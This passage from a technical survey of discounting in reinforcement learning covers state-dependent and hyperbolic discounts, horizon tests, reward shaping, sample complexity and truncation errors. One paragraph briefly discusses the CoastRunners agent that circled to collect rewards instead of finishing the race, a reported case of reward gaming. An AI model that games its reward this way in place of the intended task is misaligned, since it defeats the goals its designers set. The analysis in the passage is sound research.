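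A single γ of 0.975 still identified the best path, but it can rank the others wrongly. Under the true risk, path 1 is worth 0.95 and path 10 is worth 1.67, whereas at γ = 0.975 they appear to be worth 0.98 and 0.80. An agent offered only those two would wrongly choose path 1.

Hyperbolic discounting's advantage depends on knowing the distribution of risks. Halving k raised its error to 0.814, higher than that of the best single discount. When the true hazard rates were uniformly distributed, hyperbolic discounting had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Pathworld also involves only one decision, so it can't show any harm from changing plans.

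On Atari games, the hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong value-learning agent, in 14 of 19 games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a version that learned the same set of values but chose actions using a single γ, and it performed nearly as well. The improvement therefore came mostly from learning at several horizons, which probably gave the shared network more useful features, rather than from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions.

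### Discounts that depend on the state

A discount can also vary with the state and action. The drone from the first section has a ½ chance of losing its battery whenever it stays. A designer could leave this out of the transition probabilities and give staying a discount of 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 instead. The value is the same, 5/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 9.09. A transition that ends an episode has a discount of 0.

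Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rational preferences may require such discounts. He starts from seven axioms about preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The others require that:

- actions that can never occur don't affect preferences;
- the agent ranks continuation plans in the same way just before and just after it acts;
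- a policy's utility is the limit of the utilities from following it for more and more steps.

From these he derives a generalised Bellman equation:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′).

The main step uses the second listed condition, which requires the utilities of continuation plans before and after an action to rank the same lotteries in the same order. Expected utility theory then implies that the utility before the action is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility after it. The constant is the reward R and the multiple is the discount Γ. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

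Pitis illustrates this with a walker on a cliff who can jump down from a high path to a middle path and then to a low one, but can't climb back. Staying forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle and 100 on the low. The best plan, jumping down as soon as possible, is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle. Delaying it by one step reduces these values to 60 and 70.

No constant γ fits these numbers. The delays imply a reward of 60 − 70γ for a step on the high path and 70 − 80γ for a step on the middle path. The second is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever would be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, when it should be worth 50 less. All the values fit if the discount is 0.5 for a step along the high path and 0.875 for a step along the middle path.

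A discount factor can even exceed 1 on some steps, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. Suppose a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, but half the time the walker slips to the middle path, from which jumping down is worth 80. The value U of the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. This value is finite because the walker stays on the high path only half the time, which reduces the multiplier on U to 0.6.

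*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) instead starts from preferences over histories of observations and actions. The expected-utility axioms and a memorylessness condition again allow any non-negative discount, including one above 1.

A designer who only needs the optimal policy can still use a constant γ. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, a suitable choice of rewards reproduces the optimal utilities exactly. The rankings of suboptimal policies can be wrong, as in the cliff example, which matters for an agent that never finds the optimum. His argument also depends on accepting the axioms, and he offers no practical way to elicit people's preferences over abstract prospects.

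### Learning a discount for each state

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses state-dependent discounts to improve learning rather than to express preferences. Its premise is that value estimates are more reliable in some states than in others. Most algorithms rely on bootstrapping, which uses the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards that follow. A small neural network sets γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999 to control how much weight that estimate gets.

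Training this network to minimise the squared temporal-difference error fails. The error, r + γ(s)V(s′) − V(s), is the gap between a bootstrapped target and the current estimate. The network can reduce it without learning anything about the task by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on the next estimate. In Wang and colleagues' test, the discounts shrank to nearly the same value in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

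AdaGamma instead adjusts γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a return computed over several steps (five in the main experiments) with a separate reference discount. The network can't change that target directly. With this objective, the standard deviation was 0.022. Extra penalties discourage extreme discounts, but removing all of them didn't cause a collapse, so the change of target prevents it. Average reward in that test differed only modestly, 27.2 compared with 26.4.

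Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to SAC and PPO, two common algorithms that train a policy alongside value estimates. They compared AdaGamma with a fixed γ of 0.99 and with a rule that adjusts one global discount according to uncertainty. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over five runs.

| Algorithm and task | Fixed γ | Uncertainty rule | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
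| SAC, humanoid walker | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,606 ± 60 | **6,908 ± 22** |
| SAC, four-legged walker | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,621 ± 188 | **4,130 ± 1,155** |
| PPO, humanoid walker | 412 ± 40 | 434 ± 99 | **477 ± 51** |
| PPO, four-legged walker | 990 ± 114 | 1,019 ± 222 | **1,172 ± 190** |

For SAC on the humanoid, the global rule already achieves about four-fifths of the improvement over γ = 0.99. Several of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Fixing γ at AdaGamma's average discount gave lower rewards than AdaGamma, which supports the claim that varying γ across states helps. In a four-week trial on about a million users of JD Logistics, a delivery company, an AdaGamma version of a coupon recommender increased orders more than standard SAC did while spending almost the same share of sales on discounts.

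Wang and colleagues prove that the Bellman update is a contraction with factor β if γ(s) is fixed and never exceeds some β below 1. Their proof covers finite problems, but not a network that changes γ(s) while the values are still being learned. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for random actions, if the value estimates were exact for the reference discount and the data came from the current policy, the training objective would be best met by using the reference discount in every state. Differences in the learned discounts between states therefore partly reflect errors in the value estimates, so they are not a direct measure of how much the future matters in each state.

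### Choosing among several horizons

Samiei and colleagues' adaptive method keeps a separate table of action values for each of several fixed discount factors. A gating network assigns each table a weight that depends on the state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The gating network learns from the difference between this average and an undiscounted target. Training shifts weight towards tables with higher estimates when the average is below the target, and towards tables with lower estimates when it is above.

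Two features of the design limit instability. Each table learns with its own constant γ, so the gate can't alter the discount in that table's target. The weights are positive and sum to 1, which keeps the combined value between the lowest and highest estimates. However, averaging over two or more discount factors doesn't produce exponential discounting. If the weights stay fixed, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that the resulting preferences are inconsistent in some environment.

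Samiei and colleagues tested the method on three grid tasks in sequence, each lasting 4,000 episodes and offering at most 40 points. The agent first had to collect scattered rewards, then reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, and finally complete the four-room task with a large reward that disappears. Over ten runs, its return after adapting to each task stayed between 36 and 40. In the last task, it always learned to collect the large reward, worth 36 points, but collected the remaining 4 points less reliably.

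The gate was less successful at identifying the best horizon. In the four-room task, only four runs settled on discount factors that had worked well on their own, while five gave more weight to poor ones. Samiei and colleagues also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rates at each change of task and choosing a different initial learning rate for each task. They didn't compare their method with other adaptive-discount methods, and larger problems would require neural networks in place of the value tables.

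## When distant outcomes decide the best action

Samiei and colleagues' gate had to learn from experience which discount factors to favour, and it often favoured poor ones. A designer who knows something about the task can sometimes work out directly whether rewards beyond a given step could change the current choice.

### A test for a single choice

Let Q_H(s, a) be the highest expected return over the next H steps if the agent starts with action a. The H-step action gap is the difference between the best and next-best actions on this measure. After H steps the agent is in some state, whose optimal value lies between V_min and V_max, the lowest and highest over all states. Rewards after step H therefore add between γ^H V_min and γ^H V_max to the value of any action:

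Q_H(s, a) + γ^H V_min ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q_H(s, a) + γ^H V_max.

In the worst case, the leading action ends in the least valuable state and its rival in the most valuable one. The lead then shrinks by γ^H(V_max − V_min), which is γ^H times the span of the optimal values. Later rewards can't change the choice if

H-step action gap > γ^H × span.

The reasoning behind the turnpike theorem applies to a single state. In the two-branch example, a planner that looks ten steps ahead chooses the steady branch because the delayed branch gives no reward within those ten steps.

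| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady branch's lead after 10 steps | 6.51 | 9.56 |
| Span of the optimal values | 12.25 | 100 |
| Most that later rewards can change | 4.27 | 90.4 |
| Test | passes | fails |

At γ = 0.9, the steady branch is the right choice regardless of the rewards after step 10, and the first eight steps are enough to show this. At γ = 0.99, later rewards reverse the choice.

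A failed test doesn't prove that later rewards matter, because the test assumes the worst case. The span is usually unknown, but a planner can replace it with an upper limit. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the span is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ). For the two branches at γ = 0.9, this limit is 20, and using it raises the number of steps the test needs from 8 to 12. Knowing more about how the task works can give a much lower limit or make the test unnecessary.

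### Whether actions affect later states

Suppose a market stall sells either umbrellas or sun hats each day. The right product earns 10 on a sunny day and 4 on a rainy day, and the wrong one earns nothing. The stall has no effect on the weather, so the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s) V(s′),

where the second term is the same for both products. It cancels when the stall compares them, so choosing the product that earns more today is optimal at every γ, including 0.

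The span test can't detect this. If the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.99, then at γ = 0.99 a sunny day is worth 201 more than a rainy one. The test would need 390 steps to confirm a choice that is already correct after one step.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, take control into account. They consider a planner that has an accurate model but uses a lower γ than the evaluation discount, γₑ, and they limit the resulting loss with properties of the task. One of these is the action variation δ. To compute it, take two actions in the same state, add up the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, and find the largest total over all states and pairs of actions. It is 0 if actions never affect the next state and at most 2, which is common in deterministic tasks.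 Another property, κ, is the span of the optimal values at the lower γ. As Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate the result, the loss is at most

(δ/2) κ (γₑ − γ) / [(1−γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − δ/2))].

The quantity δ/2 is the most probability that changing the action can shift to different next states. If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and γₑ = 0.99, then κ is at most 10, and the bound depends on δ/2 as follows.

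| Largest shift in probability, δ/2 | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 82.6 |
| 0.01 | 45.2 |
| 0.001 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 0 |

A low γ can therefore be unsafe even when actions have little effect on each step. If actions shift 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the chance that two policies lead to the same sequence of states for 100 steps can be as low as about 37 per cent. The limit on the loss is small only when δ/2 is well below 1 − γₑ.

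Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring δ only in states where the policy for the lower γ differs from the Blackwell-optimal one. Strong control in other states then doesn't loosen the bound, and the bound is zero when the two policies agree. Computing it requires both policies, so it is more useful for explaining a loss than for predicting one.

In many tasks, the agent controls some things but not others. *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that allocates beds during a pandemic. The hospital can't control how many patients arrive, which is the largest source of uncertainty, but it still has to consider the future because a bed it fills today may still be occupied tomorrow. If every patient left by the end of the day, it could allocate each day's beds without considering later days.

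### Whether the agent can undo a mistake

Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it chooses a suitable policy. The smallest such D is the diameter of the problem. With rewards between 0 and r_max, an agent in a poor state can always head for the best state and act optimally from there. The journey delays the value of the best state by a random number of steps τ with a mean of at most D. The average of γ^τ is at least γ^D, so

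V(s) ≥ γ^D V_max.

The span is therefore at most (1 − γ^D)V_max. Since V_max is at most r_max/(1−γ), and 1 − γ^D is at most D(1−γ), this gives

span ≤ D × r_max,

however close γ is to 1. A single wrong action can also lose up to r_max immediately, for a total of at most (D + 1)r_max. Denis quotes a similar result from Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen, which limits the difference in value between actions to (1 − γ^(D+1))V_max.

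This limit disappears if the agent can't undo a mistake. In the two-branch example the choice is irrevocable, and choosing the steady branch loses an amount that grows with 1/(1−γ). If the agent could instead leave the steady branch for the delayed one at any step, taking the steady branch once and then switching would lose only 2γ¹⁰ − 1.

| γ | Loss if the choice is irrevocable | Loss from one mistake if it can switch |
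|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 980 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 9,980 | 0.998 |

The ability to switch doesn't change which branch is best. The breakpoint is still 0.933, so an agent trained at γ = 0.9 prefers the steady branch at every step and never switches. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, it still loses the full 80.9. Switching back protects an agent from an occasional error, but not from one it repeats because its discount factor is too low. Denis makes a related criticism of the action gap, which measures the value lost when an agent departs from the optimal policy only once.

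The diameter can also greatly overstate the span. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1,000 steps to reach a remote storeroom that contains nothing useful, but only one step to leave it. The diameter is at least 1,000, but starting in the storeroom barely reduces the robot's total reward, because what matters is how long it takes to get from a poor state to a good one. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) makes the general point for undiscounted problems, where the diameter is an upper limit on the span of the relative values but can be arbitrarily larger.

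A small span shortens the horizon the test requires, but not always by much. With D = 10, rewards between 0 and 1, and an H-step action gap of 1, the test needs at least 225 steps to pass at γ = 0.99, compared with 459 without the limit on the span. At γ = 0.999, it needs 2,297 steps instead of 6,905. This is still far more than the ten steps that can repair any mistake in the task, because γ^H falls slowly.

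### How quickly the starting point stops mattering

An agent that can return to a good state may choose not to. In some tasks, however, random events bring the process to the same long-run pattern from any starting state. This is called mixing, and it makes differences between states fade faster than they would from discounting alone.

Suppose a task has two states, and under the optimal policy the process switches states with probability ¼ at each step. If one state is worth 1 more than the other at the next step, starting in that state raises the expected next value by only ¾ − ¼ = ½. At γ = 0.99, each round of value iteration therefore multiplies an error in the difference between the two values by 0.99 × ½ = 0.495, but multiplies an error common to both by 0.99. Reducing the error in the difference 1,000-fold takes ten rounds. Reducing the common error by the same factor takes 688, but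 that error doesn't affect the choice of action.

The ½ in this example is the second-largest eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix, which measures how slowly the effect of the starting state fades. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* proves more generally that, in finite problems with a unique optimal policy, relative values converge at a rate arbitrarily close to γλ per step, where λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. Because λ can be below 1, relative values may converge even without discounting.

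*On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (Mustafin and Olshevsky, 2024) proves that value iteration converges at a rate faster than γ if the unique optimal policy is aperiodic and keeps returning to every state. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues, 2025) estimates how this changes the number of rounds needed. The standard guarantee divides by log(1/γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The new estimate divides by log(1/γ) + log(1/m), where m measures mixing per step. With m = 0.9, the new divisor is about 11 times the old one at γ = 0.99 and 106 times at γ = 0.999.

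These rates describe the later rounds of value iteration and depend on the optimal policy, which is not yet known during planning. A different kind of guarantee is available if mixing happens whatever the agent does. Suppose every action in every state has at least a 10 per cent chance of sending the process to the same central state. That 10 per cent chance adds the same amount to every action's value, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. The remaining problem is equivalent to one with a discount factor of 0.9γ.

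At γ = 0.99, the equivalent discount factor is 0.891, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about nine. With rewards between 0 and 1, an action gap of 1 in the equivalent problem passes the test at horizons of 20 steps or more, compared with 459 or more without the central state. Mustafin and colleagues generalise this transformation and show that it leaves every action's advantage over a given policy unchanged.

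Neither kind of mixing occurs in the two-branch example, because an agent on one branch never reaches the other. A deterministic cycle also doesn't mix, since an agent that starts one step behind another stays one step behind.

### Whether nearby rewards compete with distant ones

A distant reward can decide the best action even at a low γ if no nearer reward favors a different action. Suppose moves are deterministic and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. A route of k steps has value γ^(k−1), so the shortest route is best at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, the agent still prefers a route of 20 steps to one of 22, although the values are only 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²¹.

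An exact planner can use such tiny differences, but a learning agent that approximates its values may not be able to. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) reports experiments that isolated the effects of γ, and attributes the failure to how much the action gaps vary between states rather than to their small size. At γ = 0.5, for example, a gap 20 steps further from the goal is about a million times smaller. Multiplying all rewards by a million would enlarge both gaps but leave their ratio unchanged. Van Seijen and colleagues find that lower discount factors work when the agent learns values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the gaps more similar.

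If moves are risky, the best choice can depend on γ even with a single goal. Suppose a two-step route has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a trap, while a ten-step route is safe. The short route is worth 0.8γ and the safe one γ⁹, so the safe route is better only if γ is above 0.972. Denis cites Koenig and Liu for the general point that discounting can favour a short, risky route over a long, safe one.

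A small reward nearby also creates a threshold for the discount factor γ. This happens in what Denis calls "distracting" problems, such as one where an agent can stay with a small reward or travel to a larger one. The threshold follows from the breakpoint formula and depends on the two rewards and the distance between them. Denis points out that knowing only two of these three quantities is not enough to choose a safe γ. With rewards of 0.01 and 1 per step, a γ of 0.99 is high enough to make travelling the better choice if the larger reward is 458 steps away, but not if it is 459.

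Denis also tested delayed Q-learning, which guarantees a nearly optimal policy with high probability, on a distracting problem where the threshold for γ is about 0.847. When γ exceeded the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰ and the permitted error was 0.05, all five runs learned to stay with the small reward, after about 26 billion steps each. At γ = 0.85 with a permitted error of 0.1, all five found the better policy, after about 100 billion steps. The measured differences in value between the policies were about 0.0005 and 0.0025 respectively, far below the permitted errors. Either policy would therefore have satisfied the guarantee in both settings, and the five successes at γ = 0.85 are weak evidence that a slightly higher γ solves the problem.

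Denis suggests that the same problem explains why an OpenAI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. This explanation works only if finishing eventually leads to more reward than circling. If circling gives rewards forever and finishing gives a single one, raising γ makes circling more attractive.

### How the reward is written

Two reward functions can describe the same goal but require different amounts of foresight. Changing the reward function can also change the goal by accident. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 per step to the single-goal task to encourage the agent to keep moving. Reaching the goal ends these bonuses, so the agent should do it only if the goal's reward of 1 exceeds the discounted value of the later bonuses, 0.1γ/(1−γ). This is true only for γ below 0.909, and an agent with a higher γ avoids the goal forever.

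Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without changing the optimal policy. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. Over a whole run, the additions sum to

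[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The total depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's value by the same amount. In episodic tasks, the terminal state must have a potential of 0, or the way an episode ends would affect the total.

If the potential of each state is its optimal value, the shaped reward for an action becomes

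r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

on average. This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent that considers only the immediate reward therefore acts optimally. In the two-branch example with γ = 0.99 in the shaping formula, the steady branch has a shaped reward of 1 + 99 − 180.9 = −80.9, and the delayed branch has 0. The agent's own discount factor can be 0 or any higher value, because no policy can do better than 0 at every step.

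Finding that potential requires solving the original problem, so the designer has to do the looking ahead instead of the agent. An approximate potential can still help. Over H steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^HΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), which affects the agent's choices in the same way as giving a planner Φ as its terminal value. The test then uses the span of V − Φ instead of the span of V. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a shaped action gap of 1, a potential accurate to within 2 in every state reduces the required horizon from 459 steps to 138.

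The guarantee requires the agent and the shaping formula to use the same γ. If the potential is imperfect, an agent with a lower discount factor may choose differently from both the original agent and an unshaped agent with that lower discount factor.

### How much lookahead learning needs

Whether a distant reward determines the best action is a different question from how hard that action is to find. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses a simple algorithm to study the second question. At each step of an episode, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random actions, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves to the next step.

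With A actions per state and episodes of T steps, this takes T²A^k m steps in total, or T²A^H, where

H = k + log_A m.

Laidlaw and colleagues define the "effective horizon" as the smallest H that yields an optimal policy at least half the time. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, but it measures something different and is infinite in their calculations, which all use γ = 1.

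In one task, an agent makes ten choices between two actions, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, which arrives at the end. Even after the correct first action, random play finds that sequence on average once in 512 runs. The algorithm therefore needs hundreds of runs per action to detect that this action is better, and its effective horizon is about 1 + log₂ 512 = 10, the full length of the episode. In a second task, each correct action adds 1 to the final reward, so the correct first action raises the average reward under random play from 4.5 to 5.5. A few dozen runs can reveal this difference, and the effective horizon grows only logarithmically with the length of the episode. The span test fails in both tasks over any horizon shorter than ten steps, because no reward arrives before the end.

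Lefebvre and Durand describe Laidlaw and colleagues' measure as closely resembling 1/(1−γ) at the Blackwell discount factor, but either can be much larger than the other. In the task with one rewarded sequence, any positive γ is enough, while the measure is at its maximum. In the two-branch example, γ must exceed 0.933, but one sufficiently long run of each branch shows which is better.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks for which they computed every state and transition. The tasks include 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid tasks, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of the tasks, it was optimal at every step to choose the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of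 the other 51.

They then compared the number of steps that several theories predict with the number that PPO and DQN (which learns action values) needed. The table gives rank correlations for the tasks each algorithm solved.

| Prediction based on | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the episode length | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' measure | **0.81** | 0.74 |
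| The other algorithm's result | 0.77 | **0.77** |

Their measure predicts the order of difficulty about as well as the results of one algorithm, PPO or DQN, predict the other's. Its estimates of the number of training steps are less accurate, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the measure is at most 10.2, which gives an upper limit of about 180 million training steps. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

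The evidence on reward shaping is less clear. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted and actual changes in the number of steps. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning-window measure, it was lower for PPO, at 0.20, but higher for DQN, at 0.70.

Computing the measure requires a complete table of the task, so it is more useful for explaining results than for choosing a horizon in advance. It also does not account for generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

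Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) address part of this gap in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the previous action repeats. In more than half of the tasks, choosing each action as if all later actions would be random still achieved at least 95 per cent of the optimal return. They also built an algorithm that explores randomly, estimates values with a neural network, and looks only a few steps ahead. It matched PPO and DQN in 85 per cent of the tasks that both solved, and never succeeded where both failed. It failed in some tasks where PPO or DQN succeeded, so looking a few steps ahead from random play doesn't account for everything these algorithms learn.

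## Errors in value estimates learned from experience

Most of the calculations so far used exact values, which require a known model of the task. Algorithms such as PPO and DQN have to estimate values from a limited number of runs. Their estimates contain random noise and systematic error, and both can grow as γ approaches 1.

### Full returns and bootstrapped estimates

The most direct way to estimate a state's value is to run the policy from that state many times and average the discounted returns. This gives the right answer on average, but every later reward adds noise. If each reward has independent noise with variance s², the reward t steps away contributes γ^(2t)s², so the variance of the return is

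s²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = s²/(1−γ²).

With bootstrapping, an agent that moves from s to s′ with reward r shifts its estimate V(s) a small distance towards r + γV(s′). This target contains the noise of only one reward, but it also contains any error in V(s′). Suppose that every update adds a constant error b. The error at s′ feeds into the estimate for s, so the final error e satisfies e = b + γe, which gives

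e = b/(1−γ).

| γ | Standard deviation of one full return | Built-up bootstrapping error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3s | 10b |
| 0.99 | 7.1s | 100b |
| 0.999 | 22.4s | 1,000b |

Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth, but more data does not reduce b/(1−γ) as long as b persists. The figures in the noise column also hold only if the noise is independent from one reward to the next. If a single coin toss at the start of a run determines whether every reward is raised or lowered by s, the standard deviation is s/(1−γ), or 100s at γ = 0.99.

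Some algorithms create a constant error themselves. Q-learning, on which DQN is based, bootstraps from the highest estimated action value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose every state has two equally good actions and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate is 0.056 too high on average. If this recurs at every update, the error builds up to about 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5.6 at γ = 0.99.

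An agent can also add up n real rewards before it bootstraps. This multiplies the error in the value estimate it bootstraps from by γⁿ but adds the noise of n rewards. Ten steps remove 65 per cent of that error at γ = 0.9 but less than 10 per cent at γ = 0.99.

### From value errors to lost reward

An agent that acts greedily on its estimates picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′), averaged over next states. If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, the argument that bounded the loss from replanning applies here too. Each choice is worth at most 2γε less than the best, which limits the total loss to

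2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1−γ).

If the agent learns action values instead, it compares them directly, so γ does not reduce the error in each choice. The policy loss is then at most 2ε/(1−γ), as *Upper bounds on policy loss* proves. Singh and Yee (1994) used such bounds in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* to show that small errors in approximate values can't make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad.

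The loss can come close to the bound. Suppose an agent in state A can stay for a reward of 0 or move to state B for a reward of 1.9, and B gives 1.9 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, both states are worth 190. If the agent estimates A at 191 and B at 189, it computes 0.99 × 191 = 189.09 for staying and 1.9 + 0.99 × 189 = 189.01 for moving. It therefore stays forever and receives no reward. Errors of about half a per cent have reduced its discounted return by 190, compared with a bound of 198.

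The example works only if the two errors have opposite signs and never change. If both estimates were 1 too high, the agent would move. An agent that kept learning while in A would receive rewards of 0, lower its estimate of A and eventually leave.

### How much experience an agent needs

Suppose an agent can sample the result of any action in any state as often as it likes, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that estimating the optimal action values to within ε takes a number of samples of order

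|S||A| / [(1−γ)³ε²],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the worst case.

The number of samples needed per action grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ), although a simpler argument gives the fourth. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so n samples of an action estimate the expected next value with an error of order 1/[(1−γ)√n]. This error recurs at every step, which multiplies it by up to another 1/(1−γ). Setting the result equal to ε gives n of order 1/[(1−γ)⁴ε²]. This is too high because the next state's value can't be highly uncertain at every step of a run. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which limits its variance and therefore the sum of the variances that the individual steps contribute. Accounting for this limit reduces the power to three.

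For a fixed ε, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the worst-case requirement by 1,000. Much of this increase comes from the larger scale of the values. If ε is instead set to a fixed percentage of the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), the requirement grows only tenfold.

Because of the factor 1/ε², halving the error takes four times as many samples. With a known model, value iteration halves its error every 69 rounds at γ = 0.99. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also contrasts planning with a known model, which converges geometrically, with learning from sampled transitions, which has slower guarantees.

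Some later results barely depend on the horizon. Zhang, Ji and Du showed in 2021 that, in tasks with episodes of H steps, the number of episodes an agent needs can grow only logarithmically with H. They assume that the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If each reward can be as large as 1, the total can reach H. Rescaling the total to at most 1 shrinks the permitted error from ε to ε/H, so the number of episodes needed again includes a factor of H². These results are also stated in episodes, each of which still takes H steps.

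### How a low discount factor can hurt learning

Training with a lower γ reduces noise and accumulated error, requires less data, and protects against errors in a learned model, which the next section covers. However, agents that use function approximation often fail when γ is low.

In 2019, van Seijen and colleagues studied this failure in a row of 50 states with an exit at each end, where going left was optimal at every γ. They updated all states and actions in repeated sweeps, so poor exploration could not be the cause. With a separate value for every state, the agent learned the optimal policy at every γ. With overlapping features that each covered two, three or five neighbouring states, it failed when γ was below a threshold, even though the features could represent the correct values exactly at any γ. The threshold was higher for wider features.

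Experiments contradicted two common explanations. If small action gaps were the problem, multiplying all rewards by 100 should have improved performance, but it made no significant difference. If the problem was the gaps' small size relative to the values, adding 100 to every action value should have made performance worse, but it did not.

The remaining explanation was the one described earlier, that action gaps differ too much between states. If the only reward in this row is 1 at the left exit, the gap one step away is 1.6 times as large as the gap 49 steps away at γ = 0.99, but about 280 trillion times as large at γ = 0.5. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that minimising squared error leads to errors of similar size in all states, even though the distant states need far greater accuracy. They note that this account needs more experiments.

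Their remedy, learning on a logarithmic scale, would by itself underestimate values when outcomes are random, because the average of several logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. To avoid this, Van Seijen and colleagues average random outcomes on the ordinary scale, with a separate learning rate, before converting them to logarithms. They added this method to DQN and tuned both versions on six Atari games, where the best γ was 0.96 with the logarithmic scale and 0.99 without it. Setting γ to 0.5 or 0.1 did not improve performance, so the method extended the usable range of γ but did not make very short horizons practical for these games.

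### Cut-offs mistaken for terminations

Training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. This cut-off differs from a termination, the real end of the task, after which there is no more reward. If the code treats the two alike, the agent learns value estimates as if a continuing task were about to end.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever and γ = 0.99, so its true value is 100. Training stops every episode after 100 steps, and the agent's state doesn't include the time step. If the agent estimates the value by averaging the discounted returns from every step, each summed only to the cutoff, it gets about 37, because the returns fall from 63.4 at the first step to 1 at the last.

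One-step bootstrapping gives a different wrong answer. On 99 of every 100 steps, the target is 1 + 0.99V. On the last step it is 1. The estimate therefore settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives V ≈ 50. The agent has in effect learned that the task ends with a probability of 1 per cent after each step. If it bootstraps at the cut-off too, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.99V and the estimate returns to 100.

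| γ | Step limit | True value | Full returns | One-step bootstrapping | Bootstrapping at cut-offs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 50 | **100** |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 91 | **100** |
| 0.999 | 100 | 1,000 | 49 | 91 | **1,000** |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 500 | **1,000** |

With a 100-step limit, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the task's true value by ten but less than doubles either faulty estimate. An engineer who saw little benefit from a higher γ might blame noise instead of the one line of code that caused the error.

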